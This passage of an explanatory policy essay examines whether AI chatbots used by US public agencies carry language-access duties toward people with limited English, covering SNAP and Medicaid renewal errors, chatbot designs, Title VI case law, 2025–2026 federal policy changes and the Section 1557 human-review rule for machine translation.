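# Should AI tools used for public services carry language-access obligations?

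## Public-service chatbots and people with limited English

A public-service chatbot is an automated text or voice tool that answers questions from the public for a government body or its contractor. Agencies in the United States use them for questions about benefits, taxes, health coverage and permits. Some users have limited English. Language access means making a service usable for them through translation, interpretation or staff who speak their language.

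Suppose a Spanish-speaking parent's family gets food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which reaches 42 million people, and the family's current eligibility period ends on August 31. In July the state mails a notice. The parent isn't sure what it means, so she opens the chatbot on the state's SNAP website and asks in Spanish when she has to renew. Under the *SNAP Recertification Toolkit* (2018), the US Department of Agriculture's guidance to states, a household that wants no gap in its benefits must apply 15 days before the period ends, which in this case is mid-August. No household may stay on the program past the end of its period until the state has made a new eligibility decision. If the chatbot gives only the August 31 date and the parent applies on August 30, the state still has to interview her and check her documents, so the money does not arrive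 in September.

Even the word "renew" is ambiguous. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* distinguishes the periodic report, which most recipients file about six months after applying or renewing, from recertification, which means applying again. A recipient might mean either. The time between recertifications also varies. Montana DPHHS's *Recertification*, a chapter of that state's SNAP manual, sets it at 12 months for most households and 24 months for those whose members are all elderly or disabled and have no earnings. The answer "once a year" can therefore be correct in general but wrong for the person asking.

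For the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites’ Chatbot Services* (2024), Rutgers University researchers reviewed 56 state and territorial SNAP websites and found chatbots on 11. Four of these, in Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts, worked in Spanish. When asked questions in Spanish, some could not distinguish "when" from "how" and gave links to English pages instead. One could not interpret the word "SNAP". The researchers coded their observations qualitatively, so the audit provides no error rate, and it covers tools from 2024 or earlier.

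A wrong renewal date is a serious error, meaning a wrong answer that could cause the user to lose a benefit or a right, miss a deadline, or suffer harm to their health. Gupta, Waxman and Karpman (2025), in *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits*, found that 13 percent of working-age adults in SNAP families lost benefits during 2024 because they could not renew on time. They cite an estimate that people who miss the deadline lose an average of $550 in benefits over the following year. Among those who missed it, 40 percent had too little time after the notice came and 22 percent found the paperwork too hard to understand or complete, though these shares are based on only 182 people. They break the losses down by age, work and children, but not by language.

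A study of Medicaid renewals in Illinois, which appears in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), found that people with limited English were over five times as likely as others to lose their coverage. Of those surveyed, 99 percent said their renewal notice had come in English. If a chatbot gives a bad answer, an English speaker can check it against the notice, but someone who cannot read the notice may have to rely on the chatbot.

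### Who has limited English

The federal government counts people as limited English proficient (LEP) if they speak English less than "very well". By that measure the country had 27.6 million LEP people in 2023, or 8.7 percent of the population over age five. Puerto Rico, which the Census Bureau counts separately, has another 2.3 million. About 19 percent of LEP people were born in the United States.

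| Language | LEP speakers | Share of all LEP people | Share of the language's speakers who are LEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 17.6 million | 64% | 41% |
| Chinese (including Mandarin and Cantonese) | 1.8 million | 7% | 52% |
| Vietnamese | 899,000 | 3% | 57% |
| Korean | 557,000 | 2% | 52% |
| Tagalog | 544,000 | 2% | 30% |
| Arabic | 484,000 | 2% | 34% |
| Russian | 436,000 | 2% | 44% |

*Census Bureau figures for 2023, from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.*

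A chatbot that works in English and Spanish leaves out about 10 million people with limited English proficiency. National language rankings are also a poor guide to which languages a particular office needs. In Colfax County, Nebraska, where meat-processing plants have drawn workers from Latin America, Sudan and Somalia, about a third of residents have limited English proficiency.

The count comes from a survey question about how well each member of a household speaks English. People judge themselves by different standards, and the question doesn't cover reading and writing, which using a text chatbot requires. Still, the measure works reasonably well. When Census Bureau researchers compared similar self-ratings with scores on a 2003 literacy test, people who rated their English "very well" scored on average in the same band as people who spoke only English, while those who answered "well"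 scored one band lower.

A text chatbot would be of little use to some people with limited English, no matter how well it translated. Many Native American languages have no long written tradition, so fluent speakers may not read them. Mixteco, an indigenous language of Mexico that many California farm workers speak, has more than 50 variants, and speakers of one often cannot understand another.

Use of benefits differs sharply by language. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites 2019 estimates that about 93 percent of eligible English speakers in California had enrolled in SNAP, compared with 58 percent of Spanish speakers, 51 percent of Vietnamese speakers and 16 percent of Mandarin speakers. Language cannot explain all of the difference, because some immigrants avoid benefits for fear of harming a green card application, and researchers have trouble separating such causes. But the gaps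 are wide enough that better information in the right language could plausibly raise enrollment considerably.

### Three ways a chatbot handles another language

States have begun to build public chatbots on large language models, AI systems that can generate text in many languages. In June 2025, Maryland launched a bilingual chatbot for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children, according to the Office of the Governor of Maryland's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*. Other chatbots are much simpler and match keywords to prewritten replies. How a chatbot handles a question in Spanish and where errors are likely to occur depend on its design.

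A chatbot can answer directly, taking in a Spanish question and producing a Spanish answer with no English version in between. The prototype in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* shows how a team might build one. Its developers cut the content of New Jersey's SNAP website into small chunks. When a question comes in, the software retrieves chunks that seem relevant, and an OpenAI language model uses them to write an answer in English, Spanish or another language. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

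Retrieval is one weak point. If the underlying pages are in English, a Spanish question about *when* to renew may pull up the passage on *how* to renew, and the model will then write a fluent answer to the wrong question. The model may also add something that isn't in any retrieved passage, or use a Spanish term that differs from the one on the state's forms, so that the parent cannot match the answer to her form. And if the mid-August date isn't on the website, the chatbot has no sound basis for giving it in any language. English speakers then get the same bad answer, and both groups could miss the deadline even if the language gap (the difference between a tool's accuracy in English and in another language on the same questions) is zero.

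**Translating in and out.** Software translates a Spanish question into English, an English chatbot answers it, and the software translates the answer back into Spanish, with no human translator involved. The agency maintains one chatbot and adds languages around it, but an error at any of the three steps can make the answer wrong. If each step went right 95 percent of the time and the failures were independent, the whole chain would go right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 of the time. About one answer in seven would be wrong, compared with one in twenty for an English speaker. These numbers are only an illustration. Real failures are not independent, and many translation errors do no harm.

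This design can also hide translation errors from staff. If the software mistranslates the parent's question, staff who read the English log may see a sensible question followed by a correct answer. To notice the error, someone has to read both the parent's question and the chatbot's reply in Spanish.

A website translation widget, often a language menu at the top of the page, runs the page's fixed text through machine translation. When a chatbot uses buttons and prewritten replies, a user who selects Spanish sees those replies in Spanish only if the widget also translates the chat window. If it doesn't, the chat stays in English on a page that is otherwise in Spanish. The chatbot may also match only English keywords, even when the user types a question in Spanish.

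Translation widgets on government websites can change the meaning of the text even when they work. In 2021, the English page of Virginia's health department described the COVID-19 vaccine as "not required", but the machine-translated Spanish page called it "not necessary". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that machine translation on government websites fails in some browsers, such as those that block pop-ups, and that users with limited English often have trouble finding the translation tool.

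### Fixed text and generated answers

The Virginia mistake was at least on a public page, where every reader saw the same words until someone noticed the error. Translated forms and notices are also public and the same for every reader. An agency writes the text once, a translator puts it into Spanish, and a second person can check it before thousands of people rely on it. If they miss a mistake, one correction fixes it for every later reader.

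A chatbot writes each answer when the user asks for it, so two parents who phrase the same question differently may get different dates. Each reads the answer as soon as the software produces it, which leaves no time for qualified human review, in which a person with proven skill in both languages and the subject checks the machine's output. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Language Access in Digital Portals and Data Collection Systems* (2023), warned that machine-translated web content is likely to be inaccurate and confusing unless a competent human translator checks it first. That advice predates the 2025 change in federal language policy. Its practical point still stands, but it assumes that text can be checked before anyone reads it.

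Agencies can work around this to some degree. They can limit a chatbot to replies that a translator has already approved, though this leaves many questions unanswered. They can test it on sample questions before launch and read transcripts afterwards. They can also keep an employee between the software and the public. New Jersey did this in its unemployment insurance system by giving staff an AI translation assistant, StateScoop reported. For a chatbot that talks to residents directly, the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) recommends answers that draw on official documents, dedicated quality checks in both languages, and a clear route to human help. Passing a user to a person who can help in the user's own language is called human handoff. Of these measures, only using approved replies and keeping an employee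 between the software and the public can stop a particular wrong answer before a resident reads it.

### Translation, interpretation and meaningful access

Translation deals with written text and interpretation with speech. A text chatbot has features of both, since its answers are written but delivered live. As with an interpreter's words, nobody checks them before they reach the user. For interpreters, the safeguard is to qualify the person. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an interpreter as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, conveys information accurately and keeps to the role. An agency might similarly qualify a chatbot by testing it before use. But unlike an interpreter, who relays what an official has said, a chatbot also supplies the content, so a test of its Spanish alone would miss errors in the information it gives.

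Vital information is text a person needs to get, keep or contest a benefit, service or right. The *Language Access Progress Report* (2025), a review of how New Jersey departments carry out the state's language law, gives examples: notices that reduce, deny or end a benefit, documents about eligibility, intake forms and complaint forms. An agency can identify vital documents in advance and spend its translation budget accordingly. Separating vital information from the rest is harder with a chatbot, because users can ask about renewal deadlines and parking in the same chat, in any order.

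The legal standard is meaningful access, which means language help that is accurate, timely, effective and free to the user. This requires more than using the right language. Brian Lynip, a South Carolina teacher, gave the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights an example. A parent asked a school to put her child in third grade, but the school chose fourth because of the child's age. The school later learned that the child had missed earlier schooling in Honduras during the pandemic. The parent had made her request, but the school decided without knowing what she knew about her child. A chatbot that replies to the SNAP parent in perfect Spanish with a link to an English page fails in a similar way.

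### Three separate questions

Public-service chatbots may already have language-access obligations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by national origin in federally funded programs, and under some narrower rules. Two separate questions are whether an agency or an outsider can test a tool for compliance, and whether lawmakers should write a duty specifically for AI.

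Existing law might apply to chatbots even if nobody has a workable way to show that one fails to meet its requirements, and a good test might exist without anyone being required to run it. If existing law applies and testing works, a new duty might add little beyond clarity. It could also do harm, because an agency with doubts about a tool can decline to offer it. A Maryland official told The Baltimore Banner that the state had left an AI assistant out of its relaunched benefits portal because there was no "comfort level" with one. A strict duty would give agencies another reason to make that choice. Whether residents with limited English would be worse off depends on how good the chatbot would have been and what other help they can get.

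## Federal civil rights law and whether it reaches a chatbot

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the broadest federal law that might already govern a public-service chatbot. It forbids programs that receive federal financial assistance to exclude people, deny them benefits or otherwise discriminate against them "on the ground of race, color, or national origin". It does not mention language or software. A Spanish speaker who loses food assistance after a chatbot gives her a wrong answer would have to show that Title VI covers the chatbot, which is fairly easy. She would also have to show that serving her poorly in Spanish is discrimination by national origin, which is harder. Finally, she would need someone with the power to enforce the law, and since 2025 the federal government has narrowed what it is willing to enforce.

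### A state's chatbot as part of a funded program

Title VI applies to recipients, which are state, local or private bodies that receive federal financial assistance. State SNAP agencies are recipients because the federal government pays for benefits and part of the cost of running the program. Under the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, Title VI covers "all of the operations" of a state or local department if any part of it gets federal money. Title VI therefore applies whether the state bought its chatbot with federal or state funds, and whether a language model or a clerk supplies the answer. The state is still responsible if it hires a vendor, because Title VI regulations also forbid discrimination "through contractual or other arrangements".

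There is also no general exemption for AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Justice Department, in guidance to corporations on December 3, 2026, disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI but reminded companies of their obligations under current law. The guidance is mainly about prosecuting misconduct, so it supports the point about Title VI only by analogy.

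### How national origin came to include language

In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court considered the case of about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco who did not speak English and received no extra help learning it. They had the same schools, books and teachers as everyone else. Justice William Douglas wrote for the Court that this was not equal treatment, because students who could not understand the lessons got no meaningful education from them. An English-only chatbot resembles those classrooms because the state offers every resident the same tool, but some residents cannot use it.

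The Court relied on Title VI and a federal regulation that barred practices with a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. It did not prescribe any particular kind of help. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in a concurrence that numbers were at the heart of the case for him, and that he might have decided differently if only a few children had needed help. Federal officials later built this concern with numbers into their guidance, while the reliance on effects became the weak point of *Lau*.

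President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 13166, signed in August 2000, required each federal agency to write a plan for making its own services usable by people with limited English. *Language Access Plans*, a page on the Justice Department's LEP.gov website, lists these plans, many of them updated in late 2023. Agencies that give out federal money also had to write guidance explaining what Title VI required of recipients.

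### The four-factor test and the safe harbor

The Justice Department issued its guidance for recipients in June 2002, and other agencies modeled theirs on it. Recipients had to take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access. To decide what was reasonable, they weighed four factors, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* also summarizes:

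1. the number or proportion of LEP people who are eligible for the program or likely to encounter it;
2. how often LEP people come into contact with the program;
3. the nature and importance of the program or service to people's lives;
4. the resources available to the recipient, and the costs.

The guidance assigned no weights to the factors and set no passing score. For a SNAP chatbot, the third factor points strongly toward language help, since a household may depend on the program for food. The second is hard to measure from the chatbot's own logs. If a chatbot answers only in English, Spanish speakers will soon stop using it, and the logs will then understate how many of them need it. An agency would do better to count calls to its interpreter line or the languages that applicants list on their forms.

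Language models change the fourth factor most. In 2002, adding a language meant paying translators for every page, and a small office could reasonably say it couldn't afford to. A model that already writes Vietnamese can produce Vietnamese text at very little extra cost, but the cost of qualified human review has not fallen nearly as much. So a recipient could no longer easily argue that it cannot afford to offer the language at all, but it could still argue that it can afford only limited review.

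For written translation, the Justice Department added a numerical safe harbor. A recipient had strong evidence of compliance if it translated its vital documents for every LEP language group that made up 5 percent of the people eligible for the program or likely to be affected by it, or 1,000 of them, whichever was less. If a group reached 5 percent but had fewer than 50 members, the recipient could instead give them written notice, in their own language, of their right to free oral interpretation of the documents. These populations are invented to show how the rule worked:

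| People eligible or likely to be affected | 5 percent of them | Language groups that needed translated documents |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (a state program) | 20,000 | 1,000 people or more |
| 12,000 (a county office) | 600 | 600 people or more |
| 800 (a small town's permit office) | 40 | 50 people or more; for groups of 40 to 49, a notice was enough |

A recipient that fell short of these numbers lost the safe harbor and had to justify itself under the four factors, but it did not automatically break the law. The numbers never applied to oral interpretation, which a recipient might have to provide even for a single person.

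A chatbot fits this scheme awkwardly because its answers are not fixed documents. A state could have stayed inside the safe harbor by translating its renewal notice into Spanish, even if its chatbot answered only in English. The four factors would still have applied to the chatbot. Because food assistance is important and most states have many Spanish speakers, an English-only chatbot with no other help available would have been hard to defend. A chatbot that quickly transferred people to a Spanish-speaking worker would have been much easier to defend, because the test was about access to the program as a whole.

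### Who can enforce the law after *Sandoval*

Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A language gap in a chatbot will usually be this kind of harm. Nobody at the agency wants the Spanish answers to be worse, but the vendor tested the tool in English, the source pages were in English, and the agency didn't check any further.

The Supreme Court ruled out private claims of this sort in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driver's license exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it. She won in the lower courts under Justice Department regulations that barred recipients of federal funds from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It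 assumed without deciding that agencies could write broader regulations, but held that Congress had given private people no right to sue under them.

After *Sandoval*, residents could still sue over intentional discrimination. Only the federal government could enforce a disparate-impact claim, the kind that best fits a bad chatbot, so a resident had to complain to the federal agency that funded the program. The agency could investigate, negotiate a settlement, refer the case to the Justice Department or, after a hearing, cut off the money. The Justice Department under President George W. Bush took the view that *Sandoval* left this route intact, and it issued the 2002 guidance a year after the decision.

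A federal court has also restricted enforcement by federal agencies. Louisiana sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which was investigating whether the state's permits for industrial plants disproportionately harmed Black residents. In August 2024, Judge James Cain permanently barred the EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing disparate-impact requirements under Title VI in Louisiana. The case did not involve language, but its reasoning carries over. If agencies cannot use a ban on intentional discrimination to prohibit unequal effects from permits, it is hard to see why they could do so for translation.

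### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On March 1, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language and revoked Clinton's 2000 order. Its immediate effect on services was limited because it did not require agencies to stop producing documents or offering services in other languages. It also left Title VI unchanged, since an executive order can direct how federal agencies carry out a statute but cannot change the statute, as Forum Together's *English as the Official Language* (2025) explains.

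On April 15, 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its 2002 guidance, which was built on the old order, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). The Department gave consistency with the new order as its reason in its *Notice of Intent to Issue this Rescission of Guidance*. On July 14, Attorney General Pamela Bondi sent all federal agencies a memorandum, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It lists the 2002 guidance among the rescinded documents, along with memos on language access from Attorneys General Eric Holder in 2011 and Merrick Garland in 2022. The Department also took LEP.gov offline and, in its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025), promised replacement materials once it issues new guidance.

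The Department of Justice's accompanying press release, *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*, states that the aim is to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" and move the resources to English teaching and assimilation. Nextgov/FCW's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported that Bondi encouraged agencies to work out which services they could better run exclusively in English, and to use AI where they still needed translation. The advice to use AI seems inconsistent with the Department's own 2023 warning about unchecked machine translation. Because the memo encourages both English-only services and AI translation, a federal agency could cite it to justify either adding ten languages to a chatbot cheaply or offering it only in English.

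The Department also disavowed disparate impact as a basis for requiring multilingual services in the July memo, according to the Washington Examiner. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 had already directed all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, without first taking public comment, the Department issued a final rule that ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations, the ones Sandoval had tried to enforce.

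The December rule directly affects bodies that get Justice Department money, such as police forces and courts. It does not by itself change other departments' regulations, and a SNAP agency answers mainly to the Department of Agriculture. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), for example, had to propose its own rule. On August 10, 2026, it proposed removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with an October 9 deadline for comments (Williams, 2026, *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency’s Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*). MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal civil rights organization, objected that the proposal was arbitrary and so violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking. If HUD goes ahead, a court may have to rule on that objection. Still, the Attorney General coordinates Title VI policy across the government, so other departments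 will probably drop disparate impact too.

Other agencies have also withdrawn their advice to recipients. The Treasury's withdrawal of its 2005 guidance took effect on March 4, 2026, according to PRIA's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections*, a summary of the notice. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew its 2011 guidance on July 14, 2026. Quintero Bonilla (2026), in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*, reported that DHS plans to replace it and that its recipients must still obey Title VI until then. In November the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven more civil rights documents, some covering protections for English learners, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

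Now that the guidance is gone, federal officials are unlikely to hold a state's chatbot to the four-factor test. But the state official who runs the chatbot has also lost the safe harbor, and with it an easy way to prove compliance to a court or a later administration. Héctor Quiroga, an immigration lawyer whom Quintero Bonilla interviewed, expects institutions to interpret the same obligation differently until new guidance arrives. Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance* similarly argues that the duty remains even though the federal instructions for meeting it are gone. The company sells language services and has an interest in recipients believing this, but its reading of the law is correct.

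Under the Justice Department's newest guidance, dated November 12, 2026, agencies "should strive to operate solely in English". The public can comment until January 11, 2027, so the wording may still change. *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026) describes the guidance's subject as "Federal Agency Business". By that description, it applies to services that federal agencies run themselves, such as the Internal Revenue Service's, and does not change the duties of a state that runs SNAP with federal money.

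### Two readings of Title VI

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* also argues that the 2025 order and memo bind only federal agencies and don't change the obligations of recipients such as state and local health departments. Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), three members of Congress, went further in a letter to Trump and the Department, accusing the Attorney General of falsely claiming that *Lau* had been overturned.

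According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025), the Department's position in its July memo is that language is not the same as national origin, and that an English-only policy is unlawful only if someone adopted it in order to discriminate. The second claim is much better supported than the first.

The Supreme Court supports the Department's position on intent. The majority in *Sandoval* wrote that the Court had since rejected *Lau*'s view that Title VI itself reaches beyond intentional discrimination, so a lawyer who cites *Lau* today to argue that unequal effects alone violate the statute will lose. But the Court did not go as far as overturning *Lau*. It did not hold that the San Francisco students should have lost, or that language has nothing to do with national origin.

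Whether language can stand in for national origin is much less settled. The Department can cite *Mumid v. Abraham Lincoln High School* (2010), in which immigrant students in Minneapolis challenged a policy on testing students with limited English for special education. The Eighth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that language and national origin are not interchangeable. On this view, a policy that singles out people with limited English does not single out people from any particular country. Some LEP people were born in the United States, which gives the argument some factual support.

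On the other side, a plurality of the Supreme Court accepted in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) that for some ethnic groups and in some communities, proficiency in a language might stand in for race. In 2012 a federal court in Arizona let the Justice Department pursue a claim that Maricopa County's jails had denied language help to Latino inmates, and described language discrimination as a form of national-origin discrimination. It would be odd if the law were otherwise, because an official who wanted to keep Mexican immigrants off food assistance could do so quite effectively by refusing to deal with anyone in Spanish.

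Civil rights lawyers therefore rely mainly on proving intent, and argue that a refusal to help can be evidence of it. The case closest to that of the parent with the SNAP chatbot is *Almendares v. Palmer* (2003). Spanish-speaking food stamp recipients in Ohio alleged that officials kept failing to provide bilingual services even though they knew the effects. A federal district court let the intentional discrimination claim go forward. Like the Maricopa ruling, this early-stage decision found only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough, not that discrimination had occurred. Even the current administration seems to accept part of the argument. According to PRIA, the Treasury acknowledged when it rescinded its guidance that denying language assistance can be evidence of discrimination.

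The obstacle is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), where the Supreme Court held that officials discriminate intentionally only if they act because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Knowing that an English-only chatbot will fail Spanish speakers is therefore not enough to prove intent. Courts also look at circumstantial evidence, though. Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), they consider how heavily a decision falls on one group, the events that led up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time.

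A few invented cases show how differently the same tool could fare:

- A state launches an English-only chatbot because Spanish was not in the budget, and keeps a Spanish phone line. A private suit would almost certainly fail.
- A state's chatbot gives wrong renewal dates in Spanish twice as often as in English, and nobody has checked. This is a plain disparate impact, but there is little evidence of intent.
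- Staff report the wrong dates, the vendor offers a cheap fix, and managers refuse it without giving a reason while fixing similar errors in English. A court could infer intent from this, though it might not.
- An official switches off the Spanish version after writing in an email that the program has too many immigrants. The suit would be strong, unless the court took the view that language and national origin are wholly separate and ignored the email.

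The third case gives accuracy testing a legal use even without disparate-impact liability. A measured gap in accuracy between languages doesn't prove intent to discriminate, but once an agency has the results, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the gap. Unfortunately, this also gives a cautious agency a reason not to test.

The Department's reading does not bind the courts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges owe no deference to an agency's interpretation of a statute, whether in the 2002 guidance or the 2025 memo. The most important precedents here all predate the reversal. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the November guidance or decided whether a chatbot's failures in another language violate Title VI. The National Immigration Law Center's commentary *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025) is right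 that civil rights law survives these changes, but the surviving law mainly bans intentional discrimination, which most chatbot failures do not involve.

### Federal agencies' own chatbots

The legal basis for requiring language access is weaker for a federal agency's chatbot than for a state's, because Title VI covers only programs that receive federal financial assistance. A federal agency that deals with the public directly gives out money rather than receiving it. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), Spanish speakers sued over English-only notices about their Social Security claims. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Title VI did not apply to benefits the government pays directly. It also rejected their constitutional claims, reasoning that language alone did not define a specially protected group and that an English notice would prompt a reasonable person to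 ask someone what it meant.

Congress closed this gap for disability in 1978, when it extended Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a similar ban on discrimination, to programs that federal agencies conduct themselves. It never did the same for Title VI. Health programs are a partial exception, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Elsewhere, federal agencies' language-access duties came mainly from Executive Order 13166, a presidential instruction that gave no one a right to sue. When Trump revoked it, the general requirement for federal agencies to plan for language access ended.

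In 2026, for example, HUD redesigned the form for reporting housing discrimination and made it English-only. *NFHA Leads 79-Organization Coalition Opposing HUD's English-Only Discrimination Complaint Form* (Smith, 2026) reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and 78 other organizations took their objections to the Office of Management and Budget. They said the form would shut 9 percent of the public out of federal fair housing enforcement. If a state housing agency with federal funding had done the same, a tenant could at least have invoked Title VI against it.

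Even where a federal agency offers an answer in Spanish, users may not be able to rely on it. The IRS's *Executive Order 14224, Designating English as the Official Language* declares the English versions of all documents authoritative. A taxpayer who follows a mistranslated instruction would be held to English text that she cannot read. She would also struggle to make the government honor its mistake. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after a federal employee gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to order payment because Congress had not authorized it. The same rule applies to English speakers, but they have a better chance of spotting the error in time.

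The gap matters more as federal agencies move services onto AI. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026). A bill from the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC, 2026) would make language access plans a statutory requirement for federal agencies, which a later president could not revoke by executive order. The plans would have to meet new technical standards and identify which groups with limited English are likely to seek each agency's services.

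## Rules for particular programs, states and contractors

The federal rule that deals most directly with AI translation applies to health programs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars discrimination in those programs on several grounds, including national origin. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote its regulations under that section in 2024, it allowed machine translation but required a qualified human translator to review the result in some cases. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the rule's text in the government's online code, lists three:

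1. the underlying text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of someone with limited English;
2. "accuracy is essential";
3. the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Any one of these is enough. An answer about when to renew Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, meets the first two and probably the third.

The rule protects "each individual" with limited English whom a program serves or is likely to affect directly, so it has no numerical threshold like the one in the old Title VI safe harbor. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and it must protect the person's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. Officials judging compliance must give substantial weight to the importance of the particular communication. They must therefore hold a chatbot's reply about losing coverage to a different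 standard than its reply about parking, even in the same chat.

According to eCFR's *Definitions*, the rule binds recipients of federal money, HHS itself and the insurance exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act. It covers all the operations of a state's Medicaid program. Unlike Title VI, it also covers some services that federal agencies run themselves. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) gives Medicare, the Indian Health Service and HealthCare.gov as examples. The human-review rule would therefore apply to a chatbot on HealthCare.gov but not to one on the Internal Revenue Service's website.

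HHS's Office for Civil Rights explained the rule to health organizations in a letter of December 5, 2024, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. In an emergency, such as when an ambulance technician has no other way to talk to a patient, a machine translation may be used before it is reviewed, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where the rule doesn't require review, the organization should warn patients that the text may contain errors. The office also cautioned that an employee who merely describes herself as fluent does not count as a qualified translator.

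The regulation requires review if the text is critical, accuracy is essential, or the source is complex, so a text is exempt only if none of these conditions holds. The letter carelessly describes the exempt cases as those where the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential, "or" the source is not complex. Read literally, this would exempt a simple sentence about a deadline. The regulation controls, since the letter does not bind the public.

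### Where the health rule stands in 2026

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025. According to the Federal Register (2026) notice, the listed provisions are void to the extent that they extend the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced on June 1, 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. The machine-translation clause was still in the code on July 20.

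Three days later HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, as the Justice Department had done in December 2025. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary from an association of nonprofit services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The review clause does not depend on disparate impact, so a Medicaid agency violates it by skipping a required review, whether or not Spanish speakers end up worse off than English speakers.

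The clause could still be challenged in court. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, which HHS now reads as banning only intentional discrimination. A hospital or state could argue that such a ban gives HHS no power to require translators. HHS could reply that Congress expressly authorized it to write regulations under Section 1557, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the question without deferring to HHS. A future HHS could also rewrite the rule. The rule is binding for now, although an administration that wants fewer multilingual services may not enforce it very strictly.

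### Whether a live chatbot can comply

The regulation defines machine translation as instant, automated, text-based translation without help or review from a qualified human translator. A website translation widget and a chatbot that translates in and out of English both fit this definition. A language model that answers directly in Spanish is harder to classify because there is no English answer to translate. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal commentary, concludes that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI.

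The rule is best read as depending on where the answer comes from. If the model draws on English web pages to answer in Spanish, it is translating, and the reader runs the same risks as with any other machine translation. If the rule did not cover this, a vendor could avoid it by combining translation and answering in one step. If the model draws on Spanish pages that a qualified translator has already checked, there may be no translation to review, but the agency would still have to meet the general requirement to provide accurate language help.

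Timing is the bigger problem, because the user reads a live answer before any translator can check it. The regulation doesn't specify when review must happen, but the letter permits later review only in urgent circumstances. That is strong evidence against any argument an agency might make that a translator can read the transcripts the next morning. A routine question about Medicaid renewal is not urgent, and by morning the parent may already have acted on the answer. Testing the chatbot on sample questions before launch doesn't solve the problem either, because the rule requires review of "the translation", and a test covers only other translations by the same software.

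A chatbot that composes its own Spanish answers about Medicaid eligibility from English pages therefore probably cannot comply. An agency could comply by limiting the chatbot to Spanish replies that a qualified translator has already approved, or by having such a translator approve each draft before it is sent. It could also let the chatbot generate text only on minor matters such as office hours, with a warning about errors, and pass everything else to a qualified interpreter or bilingual employee.

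That last option relies on software to recognize important questions, and the software might mistake a Spanish question about losing coverage for a general inquiry. A chatbot using approved replies can still misread the question and pick the wrong reply, in which case the parent would miss her deadline even though a human had reviewed every sentence.

Outside health programs, human review is usually only a recommendation, as in *Introduction to translation technology* on the government's Digital.gov site.

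### Food assistance

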